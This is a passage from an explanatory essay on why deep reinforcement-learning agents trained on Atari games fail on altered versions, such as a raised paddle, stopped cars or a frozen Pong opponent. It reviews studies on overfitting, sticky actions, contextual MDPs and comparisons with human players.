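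Policy confounding is a possible explanation. An agent that always takes the same route fills the lines in the same order, so the pattern of filled lines shows how far along the route it is. With an extra line filled, the pattern matches no point on the route. Witty and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they examined the activity of the network's last layer. Boards with filled lines or a new starting place produced activity unlike anything from training, and the agent tended to earn less reward when the difference was greater.

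The researchers trained a separate control agent on each kind of change to test whether the altered boards were simply harder. The table gives each control agent's reward as a share of the ordinary agent's reward in the ordinary game.

| Change to the board | Reward of an agent trained with this change |
|---|---|
| Added line | 94% |
| Moved enemy | 74% |
| Removed enemies | 14% |
| Filled lines | 77% |
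| Random starting place | 90% |

An agent that had practised on the filled boards earned 77 per cent of the usual reward, and one that had practised with random starting places earned 90 per cent. Both versions were clearly playable, so difficulty can't explain the ordinary agent's failure on them.

The 14 per cent for removed enemies is strange. The remaining enemies keep to their usual timetable, so removing one cannot make a safe route dangerous, and a practised agent should have earned at least as much as usual. The paper doesn't explain the result. The researchers trained only one control agent for each change, so this may have been an unlucky run, or the altered game may have been faulty. A faulty game would make the ordinary agent's result with removed enemies unreliable too, and an unlucky run would leave that result without a useful control. In either case, a low score in this test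 is poor evidence that the ordinary agent failed to generalize.

The researchers also tried to train agents that would generalize better, without showing them any altered boards. Smaller networks helped in some tests. Longer training slightly reduced performance on altered boards, though it raised the score in the ordinary game. Starting every training game with 50 random moves helped most. It nearly doubled the agent's reward on all five kinds of altered board and when the agent started from positions reached by human players. When an enemy was moved, the agent did nearly as well as the control agent trained on that change.

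This supports the unfair-test reply, because the algorithm and the game were the same and only the variety of practice changed. It also suggests that the practice need not include the altered situation, since random moves in the ordinary game can never produce a board with a line filled in advance. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later reported the same pattern elsewhere, with more varied exploration and memory helping agents on both reachable tasks and similar unreachable ones. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) suggests that wider practice may teach a network to ignore differences that don't matter, so that it represents an unreachable situation much as it does a familiar one.

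The gain was still far from a full solution. If one filled line cuts the agent's reward to a tenth of its usual level, doubling the reduced reward brings it back to only a fifth.

### Changed appearance

Changing the colour of the bricks doesn't change the effect of any move, so a player who understood the game would carry on as usual. An agent's failure here may reflect its vision more than its grasp of cause and effect, because a network that has always seen red bricks may not recognise blue ones as bricks. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) that agents given a list of objects instead of the raw picture were hardly affected by changed colours, but still did badly on most changes to the gameplay.

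Some changes of appearance also take away information. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested DQN on the built-in Atari modes and difficulty levels. The manufacturer made these for human players decades before anyone trained agents on them, so they weren't designed to make agents look bad. In one mode of Breakout, the bricks are invisible except for a brief flash when the ball hits one. Agents trained on the default game averaged 43.4 points in this mode, against 67.6 for agents trained in it. In a similar mode of Space Invaders with hidden aliens, they averaged 179 against 518. The gap is proportionally larger in Space Invaders, perhaps because a player needs to see the aliens to aim at them, while a Breakout player can keep returning the ball without seeing the bricks.

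### Changed dynamics

Witty and colleagues treat changes to how a game works as a separate problem, which they call transfer learning. After an unusual start under the old rules, an agent can get back to familiar situations and continue as it did in training, but if the rules have changed, there may be no familiar situations to return to.

Tosch and colleagues took an Amidar agent that had trained with enemies on a fixed timetable and made the enemies move in other ways, such as turning at random or chasing the player. The agent did well early on, while the enemies were far away, and less well as they closed in. It also relied on a jump button that lets the player pass an enemy. Without the button, it died quickly unless the enemies kept to the old timetable. The researchers concluded that agents had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies and may have memorized their paths. But when enemies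 always take the same paths, memorizing those paths is a good way to avoid them, so the unfair-test reply is strong here.

The clearest results with the built-in modes come from Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. A collision knocks the chicken back one lane. Mode 4 has more and faster vehicles, including buses, and they can switch between two speeds. Mode 1 is almost identical but without the switching. Farebrother and colleagues describe a strategy that works in every version, going up while avoiding the traffic, though the exact timing of each crossing changes.

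After 50 million frames of training, DQN scored 31.4 in the default game. The researchers then tested it in the other modes. They also trained agents from scratch in each mode and recorded the best score possible by repeating a single action, presumably "up", for the whole game.

| Freeway | Trained on the default game | Trained on the default game with regularization | Trained in this mode | Best single action |
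|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 4 | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Mode 1 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

In mode 4, the default agent scored about half as much as an agent trained there but twice as much as a program that repeated the best single action, so some of its skill carried over. In mode 1, it scored almost nothing, while repeating one action scored about 5, so its reactions to the unfamiliar traffic were worse than not reacting at all. Mode 1 is hard for DQN to learn, since even agents trained in it averaged only 4.8, with very large differences between runs. Repeating one action is therefore a better standard of comparison there than an agent trained in that mode.

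The default score is also less impressive than it looks. Repeating one action earns 23.0 in the default game, so an agent could get nearly three quarters of its score without responding to the cars.

Farebrother and colleagues also tested the agents in the other modes every 500,000 frames during training. In mode 1, the score rose at first and then fell as training on the default game continued. Early on, the agent learned things that helped in both versions. Later it adjusted to details of the default traffic, which made it worse at mode 1. So DQN had scored higher in mode 1 earlier in training than its final 0.2, even though it had practised only the default game. In mode 4, the score levelled off without falling.

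This pattern is called overfitting, and the usual remedy is regularization, which makes it harder for a network to specialize. The researchers used two common forms. One penalizes large weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. The other, dropout, switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't depend too much on any one of them. With both, the score in mode 1 rose from 0.2 to 5.8, although the agents had trained only on the default game. The score therefore depended on the learning method as well as on the range of games the agents practised.

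The improvement in mode 1 may only mean that the regularized agent went up more often, since its score of 5.8 is close to what a single repeated action earns. The rise from 15.8 to 20.6 in mode 4 is more persuasive, because both scores are far above the single-action score of 7.5. Farebrother and colleagues also chose the strength of the regularization by trying many settings on Freeway and comparing both training and test performance. With the same settings, the score in the Breakout mode with hidden bricks fell from 43.4 to 31.0, and they concluded that regularization alone was not enough.

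### Changed reward

None of these experiments changes which events earn points. If hitting a brick started to subtract a point and nothing on the screen showed the change, the old strategy would lose points, and no player could know this before hitting the first brick. A person would soon see the score falling and try something else. In a zero-shot test the agent can't learn from its losses, so its failure wouldn't be evidence that it misunderstood the game. Kansky and colleagues' test with good and bad bricks avoids this problem because each colour kept its value.

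A fairer test would tell the agent about the new reward before it plays. An agent that plans with a model of the game could then use the same model to plan for the new reward. DQN has no obvious way to use this information, because its Q-values already combine how the game works with what used to earn points.

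## What does training on one configuration leave undecided?

The argument that the test is unfair relies on the fact that two policies can earn the same training score and then play an altered game very differently. But critics can point out that this is true of every learner, including those that cope with altered games.

### A family of games

Researchers usually describe a game as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the game's possible states, the available actions, rules for the result and reward of each action, and a way of choosing the starting state. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) added a context, a fixed feature that affects both the results of actions and their rewards. Its motivating example was a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location or device.

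A contextual MDP is a family of games, each identified by a context *c*. Kirk and colleagues use it as the common framework for zero-shot tests. For Breakout, the context could list the paddle's height, the ball's speed, the colours, and the position of any walls. The context stays the same until the game ends.

Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. Training on one configuration $c_0$ looks for

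$$\hat{\pi} \in \arg\max_{\pi} J_{c_0}(\pi),$$

while an altered-game test measures $J_c(\hat{\pi})$ in some other context. The training objective doesn't mention any other context. If two policies choose the same actions in every situation they meet in $c_0$, they get the same training score, whatever they would do elsewhere.

Researchers usually measure the drop in performance with the generalization gap, the average score in the training contexts minus the average score in the test contexts. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap only alongside the test score, because an agent that presses buttons at random scores badly in both sets of contexts and so has a gap of about zero.

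### Two policies with the same training score

In an invented, simplified version of Breakout, the ball starts in column 10, just under the bricks and 30 rows above the paddle. It moves one row per frame and one column to the right every two frames. The paddle's centre starts in column 25. The paddle reaches 8 columns to either side of its centre and can move two columns per frame. The ball bounces the same way wherever it touches the paddle.

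A tracking policy compares the ball's column with the paddle's on every frame and moves the paddle towards the ball. A timing policy ignores the screen and replays a memorized list of moves, starting with 75 frames of standing still and 15 of moving right.

| | Training game | Paddle four rows higher |
|---|---|---|
| Ball reaches the paddle's height | Frame 30, column 25 | Frame 26, column 23 |
| Timing policy's paddle at that moment | Column 25, hit | Column 25, hit |
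| Ball comes down again | Frame 90, column 55 | Frame 78, column 49 |
| Timing policy's paddle at that moment | Column 55, hit | Column 31, miss |

In the training game, the timing policy and the tracking policy both return the ball every time, so the ball follows the same path and breaks the same bricks. Further training could not separate them, because their scores never differ. With the higher paddle, the ball arrives 4 frames early at first and 12 frames early the next time. The timing policy has barely started moving and misses by a wide margin, while the tracking policy is still underneath the ball.

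The tracking policy would steer away from the ball if someone reversed the joystick. A policy that began by checking which way the joystick moves the paddle could handle that change too, with the same training score as the other two. So an agent with a perfect training score may have memorized a list, learned simply to follow the ball, or learned something about what the joystick does.

### How little deterministic Atari required

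A program called the Brute can succeed at real Atari games by memorizing moves. Machado and colleagues explain that this works because identical moves always had identical results in the original emulator. The Brute stores every sequence it has tried in a branching tree. A single attempt establishes exactly what a branch is worth, so the program works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best path so far. It then replays that path, with an occasional random move to look for a better one. It uses the screens only to track its place in the tree and can't recognise when two are similar, so nothing it learns in one place helps it in another.

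The Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games in an earlier evaluation. Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN on five games, with 50 million frames of training. They then repeated the experiment with sticky actions, a form of randomness they had added to the emulator. With sticky actions, the game has a 25 per cent chance on every frame of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one.

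| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN. Sticky actions ruined its scores, although they delay a new action by only a third of a frame on average. Each late start or stop leaves the player slightly out of place, and the Brute never corrects the error because it plays a fixed list of moves.

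DQN's scores hardly dropped with sticky actions, so it can learn to respond to the screen when the game requires it. But the researchers had trained it with sticky actions, so those scores don't show that a network trained on the deterministic games would have responded to the screen in the same way.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, examined networks that carry a memory from one frame to the next, trained on seven deterministic Atari games. The researchers converted each network into a machine with finitely many internal states. Most states have only one possible successor, but at a few decision points the next state depends on the screen. They then removed all but one branch at each decision point and checked whether the score fell.

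The Breakout machine had 2,479 states and four decision points. With those four removed, it ignored the screen completely and still scored 404. The result was the same in the other six games, including Pac-Man, where one machine had 43 decision points. In Lunar Lander, a control task outside Atari, 184 of 195 decision points remained. An earlier analysis, *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), found that the policies for Bowling and Freeway ignored the screen but concluded that the one for Breakout used it.

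The Breakout network may still have used the picture. If neither the game nor the policy involves chance, every playthrough is identical, so an observer can copy the moves into a list even if the network used the ball's position to choose them. The experiment shows that the game could be played without seeing the screen, but not what the network would have done if the paddle had been raised.

### What sticky actions repaired

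Earlier remedies were weaker. Mnih and colleagues had DQN do nothing for a random number of steps at the start of each test game. *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that this gives only 30 different starting states, which makes memorization harder but still possible. Other researchers started agents from positions reached in games played by humans. Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute still do well with both methods, because the game is deterministic once it begins.

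Sticky actions keep the game unpredictable throughout, so an agent has to react to what happens to get a high score. They don't seem to have changed which learning methods look best. According to *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, sticky actions usually lower the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow but leave Rainbow ahead. Machado and colleagues tested DQN and a simpler learner on 60 games and noticed lower scores than before only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. Breakout and Pong depend on getting a paddle into place in time. The agents may have relied on memorized timing in those two games, or the games may be harder with unreliable controls.

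Sticky actions do not vary the context. The paddle sometimes responds late, but its height never changes, so an agent can still treat it as a constant. Farebrother and colleagues followed Machado and colleagues' evaluation protocol and still found large failures in other game modes. In a mode of Space Invaders where the shields slide from side to side, agents trained on the default game scored 259, while agents trained in that mode scored 754.

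### Acting without knowing which game it is

More training levels would narrow the range of policies that score equally well in training. But Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that even then, an agent can learn the best possible policy for its training levels and still do badly on new levels from the same source.

Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95 per cent of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. With a limited number of training zoos, the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. But it may misread the maps of new zoos, and if it reads fewer than 95 per cent of them correctly, it would do better to peek.

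The researchers describe this as uncertainty about which game the agent is in. After training on limited evidence $D$, many possible games $M$ still fit what the agent has seen. The expected test score of a policy is its average over those games, weighted by how probable each one is:

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right].$$

They call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. This one is "epistemic" because the agent doesn't know which game it is playing, even if the screen shows everything. The best policy often changes its behavior when something unexpected happens, and it may choose actions that are not the best in any of the possible games. Peeking is an example, since a robot that could read the map would never need to do it.

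Ordinary training does not produce this caution. Ghosh and colleagues turned picture classification into a game in which the agent guesses what item of clothing a picture shows until it gets the answer right, losing a point for each wrong guess. When DQN misjudged a new picture, it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Agents that did equally well in training did better on new pictures if they switched to random guesses after a mistake or worked down a list of likely answers.

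Suppose the evidence makes a picture 64 per cent likely to be a shirt and 36 per cent likely to be a coat. An agent that always answers "shirt" will be stuck in 36 per cent of such games. One that tries "shirt" and then "coat" loses 0.36 points on average. If the agent can't remember its last guess, its best strategy is to guess at random, choosing "shirt" and "coat" in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, the square roots of their probabilities. It then loses 0.96 points on average, which is still much better than being stuck. A similarly cautious Breakout agent might treat an unexpectedly early bounce as a sign that the paddle's height had changed, and adjust its timing.

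To approximate such a policy, Ghosh and colleagues built an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four PPO policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalizes each one for differing from a combined policy. They tested it on four games from Procgen, a benchmark with computer-generated levels. LEEP scored higher than ordinary PPO on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth.

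This result helps both sides. Ordinary training can go wrong even when it works as designed, which supports the unfair-test reply. But LEEP learned from the same levels as PPO, so narrow training can't explain the whole failure.

Neither the theory nor LEEP helps an agent much if it trains on only one configuration. LEEP's random samples would all contain the same game. The weights $P(M \mid D)$ also depend on which games seemed possible before training, and ordinary Breakout contains no hint that the paddle might move up, the ball might speed up or the joystick might be reversed. People bring such expectations from outside the game.

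### When can any learner generalize?

It seems reasonable to expect an agent to cope if two games are similar enough. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, show that this depends on what "similar" means. Suppose two games last $H$ moves, with a total reward of at most 1. For any given move, the rewards differ by at most $\xi_r$ and the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most $\xi_{tr}$. A standard result then limits how far apart the scores of one policy can be:

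$$|V_1(\pi) - V_2(\pi)| \le (\xi_r + \xi_{tr})\,H.$$

With 100 moves and differences of 0.0001, a policy's scores in the two games differ by at most 0.02, so a policy that is good in one game is good in the other. This guarantee is useless once the differences are around $1/H$, where $H$ is the number of moves.

Malik and colleagues prove that learning can then become extremely hard, even under generous conditions. In their example, all the games have the same movement and almost the same rewards. Each game is easy to solve alone, and one policy is the best in all of them from the usual start. Finding a policy that does well across the family can still require a number of trials on the order of

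$$\min\{|A|^H,\, 2^d\},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and an action. With four actions and 30 moves, $|A|^H$ is about $10^{18}$. The small differences in reward are enough to hide the shared solution among all the possible sequences of moves.

Raising the paddle is a large change by this measure, even though it moves only a few pixels. When the ball reaches the new height, it bounces in the altered game but keeps falling in the original, so the outcomes at that moment differ completely. An agent's old policy may therefore not work in the altered game.

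However, the proof concerns the worst case, and nothing suggests that Breakout is one. Following the ball is a simple policy that works from almost any position and at many paddle heights. Malik and colleagues also prove that learning is manageable when one policy is nearly the best from every position in every game. But that result requires all the games to have the same movement, without randomness, so it doesn't cover a raised paddle either.

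Kirk and colleagues call for further assumptions for a similar reason, since someone can always design a family of games in which the training games contain no useful information about the test games. One common assumption is that the training and test contexts come from the same source, as when one program generates both sets of levels. This assumption doesn't hold for the altered Atari games, because the agents train on a single game and the test game comes from a different source.

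Other assumptions concern the structure of the games. In a block MDP, many pictures stand for fewer underlying situations, so a learner can try to ignore irrelevant details such as colour. In a factored MDP, the game divides into parts that each affect only a few others. Schema Networks make this kind of assumption.

### Which solution does a learner prefer?

Someone who thinks the agents lack a causal model can accept everything so far and still object to the reply that the test is unfair. Training never narrows the possible policies to one for any learner. A Schema Network trained with the paddle at one height has no more evidence about other heights than A3C has. If it still plays well when the paddle is moved, that is because it is designed to favour rules that also hold at other heights. On this view, a learner should be judged by which solution it learns when its training allows many.

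People who defend an agent by saying "it was never asked" explain why it might not have learned how the paddle affects the ball, but they mostly concede that it hasn't.

This objection is right that the learner matters, and experiments can show it by keeping the training games fixed. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) used distillation to train several new networks to copy the actions of the same trained agent, then averaged the copies. When the copies learned from a varied set of situations in the original training games, their average did significantly better in new contexts than the original agent.

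Their theory also shows why the number of contexts still matters. In one of their tasks, a robot arm has to reach a goal, and its shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around that goal. In training, the shoulder is at only four positions, 90 degrees apart. A good policy should work equally well at every angle. The researchers measure how well the training contexts cover the possible rotations with

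$$\kappa = \max_{g \in G}\,\min_{b \in B}\,\lVert \psi(g) - \psi(b) \rVert,$$

where $G$ contains all rotations, $B$ contains the ones seen in training, and $\psi$ turns each rotation into a matrix. In words, $\kappa$ is the distance from the worst-covered rotation to the nearest training rotation. For an idealized average over infinitely many very large networks, the error from treating rotated situations differently is at most proportional to $\kappa$.

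For simple rotations in a plane, $\kappa$ is about 0.39 with eight evenly spaced training angles and 0.77 with four. With only one, it is 2, its maximum. Averaging many networks gives the learner a useful bias, but the theoretical guarantee is very weak with a single context.

### What practice in the training game can reach

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, also by Weltevrede and colleagues, extends the distinction between reachable and unreachable states to whole contexts, classifying them by their starting states. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that success in reachable contexts hardly counts as generalization. A table listing the right action for every reachable state would succeed there without being able to handle anything new.

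By this standard, an agent that takes over an ordinary game from a person hardly has to generalize. But no sequence of moves in ordinary Breakout changes the paddle's height, so even an agent that had mastered every position in the training game might fail when the paddle is raised.

Wider practice can still help with unreachable contexts, but only indirectly. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent must walk to the centre of a small cross. Each of the four training contexts has its own background colour and starting arm. On the best routes, each colour always goes with the same correct move, so the agent can use colour as a shortcut, much as in the policy confounding that Suau and colleagues describe. The PPO agent learned all four contexts but did not reliably reach the centre when the background was white.

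The researchers then used a method they call Explore-Go, which begins each training game with a period of random exploration and lets the agent learn only from what comes after it. The agent now saw every colour on every arm, so colour no longer predicted the right move, and the agent did significantly better on the white background. Explore-Go also improved the results of DQN and PPO in a larger maze with new door and goal positions. Exploring throughout training covered more of that maze but helped less, apparently because the agent's estimates of future reward were less accurate.

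The same explanation would fit the Amidar agents that improved after practising with random opening moves. In Breakout, exploration can vary the ball's position and the brick pattern, but not the paddle's height.

*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving the context to the policy as an extra input, but finds that the field still lacks a principled understanding of how to design agents that use it. *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes other methods that infer the context from what the agent observes. In Breakout, a designer could give the network the paddle's height as a number, but the network could not learn what the number means if it never changed during training.

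## Is the comparison with human players fair?

Critics who say that a failed agent had no model of its game usually assume that a person would have coped with the altered game. The early papers assumed this without testing it. Neither Vicarious's blog post on altered Breakout nor Kansky and colleagues' paper includes a score from a human player. Witty and colleagues did recruit people to play Amidar, but only to create positions from which the agents would take over.

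The cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues gave the fullest statement of the premise in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). Their example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between drifting ice floes to build an igloo. A person could immediately try to get the lowest possible score, come as close as possible to 300 points without going over, or die as quickly as possible. Lake and colleagues argued that people learn a model of the game that they can use for any goal, while a network like DQN would need substantial retraining for a new one. This is plausible, but they didn't test how well people switch goals.

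### Making the game easier

Blüml and colleagues tested the premise in 2025. They built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered Atari games. The source code of the originals isn't public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while the game runs. Most of the changes are meant to make a game easier. In the altered Freeway, the cars stand still. In Frostbite, the ice floes line up and stop drifting. Kangaroo loses the monkeys that attack the mother kangaroo and throw coconuts as she climbs towards her joey.

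Blüml and colleagues argue that if people play an altered game at least as well as the original, difficulty can't explain why an agent does badly on it. They conclude that the agent must have been choosing the right actions in training for the wrong reasons.

The argument needs evidence that people don't find the altered games harder, so Blüml and colleagues ran an online study of 15 games, with one altered version of each. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played its altered version for 15 minutes. Participants earned £7, plus up to £3 depending on how well they played. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. According to the appendix, 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions, which leaves eight or nine per game.

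The table shows average scores before and after each change for people and two of the six deep agents. IMPALA, an actor-critic agent like A3C, handled the changes best.

| Game and change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, player looks like a paint roller | 115 → 360 | 867 → 71 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix, player becomes Obelix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 10,212 → 3,812 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
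| Bank Heist, two police cars always present | 269 → 242 | 1,064 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Bowling, only the top two pins | 110 → 192 | 34 → 41 | 45 → 62 |
| Boxing, red player | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, still ice floes | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
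| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong, opponent often stands still | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid, restricted shooting | 2,407 → 13,223 | 14,030 → 757 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner, no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

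People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10 games, and the other deep agents generally lost more.

### Relative and absolute scores

These percentages compare each player with itself. If $M$ is a player's score and $R$ is the score from random play, the change in performance is

$$\frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}.$$

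Pong scores range from −21 for a complete defeat to 21 for a complete victory, and random play scores −20.6 in both versions. People went from −15.2 in the original game to −12.2 in the altered one, a gain of 55 per cent under the formula. DQN went from 19 to −15, a loss of 86 per cent. But in the altered game the two finished within three points of each other, and both lost badly. The people were beginners with a low starting score, so their score could rise much further than it could fall.

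The formula gives odd results in other games too. In Boxing, people scored below random play in both versions, but this counts as an improvement of about half because they were slightly closer to random play the second time. In Bowling, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, but the game must be one of its 10 large losses because random play scores 90 when only the top pins are standing.

Comparing the raw scores avoids these problems and still supports the critics. DQN beat the human average in 14 of the 15 original games but in only two of the altered ones, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. IMPALA did so in 12 of the original games and five of the altered ones. Both agents have a real weakness, because small changes to the games were enough to make them lose to beginners they had usually beaten.

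Blüml and colleagues also compared the agents with professional games testers, using the testers' scores on the original games. Across a larger set of 17 games and about 30 altered versions, IMPALA's average score stayed above the professional level when the highest and lowest quarters of the results were left out. This average hides very uneven results, since IMPALA scored zero in altered Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest.

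### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

The Pong result is more informative than most because the researchers had a specific shortcut in mind. In Pong, the computer's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so its height is nearly always close to the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) had found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that trained agents use the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is.

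An importance map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice. For Pong agents, the map highlights the ball and both paddles, as it might for a player who understood the game, but it doesn't show what the network uses each of them for.

Blüml and colleagues broke the link between the ball's height and the opponent's paddle by freezing the paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The ball was still visible and moved as usual, and the opponent was, if anything, weaker. Five of the six deep agents had been winning, four of them by wide margins, and now lost by 13 to 18 points. The opponent moves in response to the ball's height, so an agent that needs the opponent's paddle to find the ball has treated an effect as a reliable guide to its cause in all circumstances, a mistake that a causal model should prevent.

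The opponent follows the ball however the agent plays, so the agent's own routine doesn't create the link between the opponent's position and the ball's, as it would in policy confounding. More exploration of the original game would therefore do little to break the link, which supports the argument that the test is unfair.

But the sixth agent, IMPALA, practised the same game and dropped only from 9 to 6, so training on ordinary Pong evidently doesn't force an agent to depend on the opponent. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting experience and its smoother updates may have helped, but they did not test this. IMPALA's network may also matter. The main text says that only IMPALA used a more complex network than DQN's, but the appendix describes a similar one for their PPO agent, so it's hard to separate the effect of the network from that of the learning method.

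### Problems with the human test

Everyone played the original game first, so they had practised for 25 to 30 minutes before they reached the altered one, and many beginners were probably still improving. Some of their gains may come from practice rather than from the change, and a control group that played the original game twice would have shown how much. In Breakout, the average rose from 8 to 10, which another quarter of an hour of practice could easily explain. But practice can't plausibly explain the increase in Freeway, where people's scores doubled once the cars stopped.

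People could also keep learning during the 15 minutes of the altered game, while the agents' networks stayed fixed, so only the agents took a zero-shot test. A person who lost the first round because of an unexpected change could play differently in the next one. People's scores from the first round alone would be more comparable to the agents' scores.

The participants also got written instructions, which explained the aim of the game, how to score and which keys to use. The example that Blüml and colleagues print is for Freeway, and it includes a warning that all cars have stopped. It isn't clear that everyone received this kind of warning, because the consent form refers to "unknown changes" and the researchers asked participants to identify the change.

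The choice of games also favours people. The researchers picked changes that hurt most agents and that they expected people to handle. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that such changes exist, but the result is weak evidence of how often agents do worse on a simpler game. Elsewhere in HackAtari, agents did better on easier games. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106. When all the bricks in Breakout turned red, PPO did slightly better.

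Another problem is that "easier" here means easier for people. Stopped cars make Freeway trivial for someone who knows that a stationary car won't run them over. A network that has only seen moving traffic receives images unlike any in its training, and if it has learned to step forward as a gap opens, it may wait forever. Control agents trained on the altered game, like those of Witty and colleagues, would show whether stopped cars make Freeway easier for a network to learn, which can't be inferred from human scores.

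Removing the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest also removes a source of points, since the kangaroo scores by punching monkeys and the submarine by shooting sharks and other submarines. Blüml and colleagues write that the Kangaroo agents put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey, which they take as a sign that the agents' goals differ from a person's. But the agents were trained only to earn points, and DQN earned three times as many as the professional testers. Its collapse without monkeys shows that it had not learned the other way to score. That is a real limitation, but it is more like the effect of a changed reward than a mistake about how the game works.

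These objections have less force in Pong, where the agent still had every object it needed and the same way to score.

### What people already know

Even a perfectly run experiment would compare an adult with a network that starts with no prior knowledge. People who have never played Frostbite still know about ice, water and falling, and most have played other video games. They may cope with an altered game because of this knowledge rather than anything they learned from the original.

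Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on prior knowledge. In their original game, a robot climbs ladders and avoids enemies to reach a princess. They didn't tell players the aim or the rules. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played a version with unfamiliar textures in place of the pictures, and took about two minutes and 6,500 key presses.

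A3C was too slow to finish, so the researchers used an agent with an extra reward for curiosity, which needed about four million actions for each version. The new textures made no real difference to it, because it had no expectations about ladders or princesses. But it learned each version from scratch. If the researchers had trained it on the ordinary pictures and then tested it on the new ones, it might well have failed, as the agents did with a red boxer.

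For the main experiment, Dubey and colleagues made a larger game, in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door. They recruited 120 people for each version and paid them $1 for finishing. The layout, the reward and the shortest route were the same in every version.

| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
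| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space as above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide the objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues masked | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. People had evidently inferred the goal of the game from the pictures.

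So many people gave up on the hardest version that the researchers raised the payment to $2.25. The time limit was 30 minutes, so the average of 20 minutes may understate how hard the game was. Many players said they could solve it only by memorizing it, which is how critics say Atari agents play. The players had lost their usual clues, but they could still rely on gravity and on the arrow keys working as usual.

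This is strong evidence that people learn games quickly because of what they already know. It is weaker evidence about how people handle altered games, because nobody mastered the original and then switched to the version with decoys. Each person played only one version. A closer test would let people master a game with every familiar clue masked, then change something small, such as the height of a platform. If they still played well, knowledge gained from the game itself would be a much more likely explanation.

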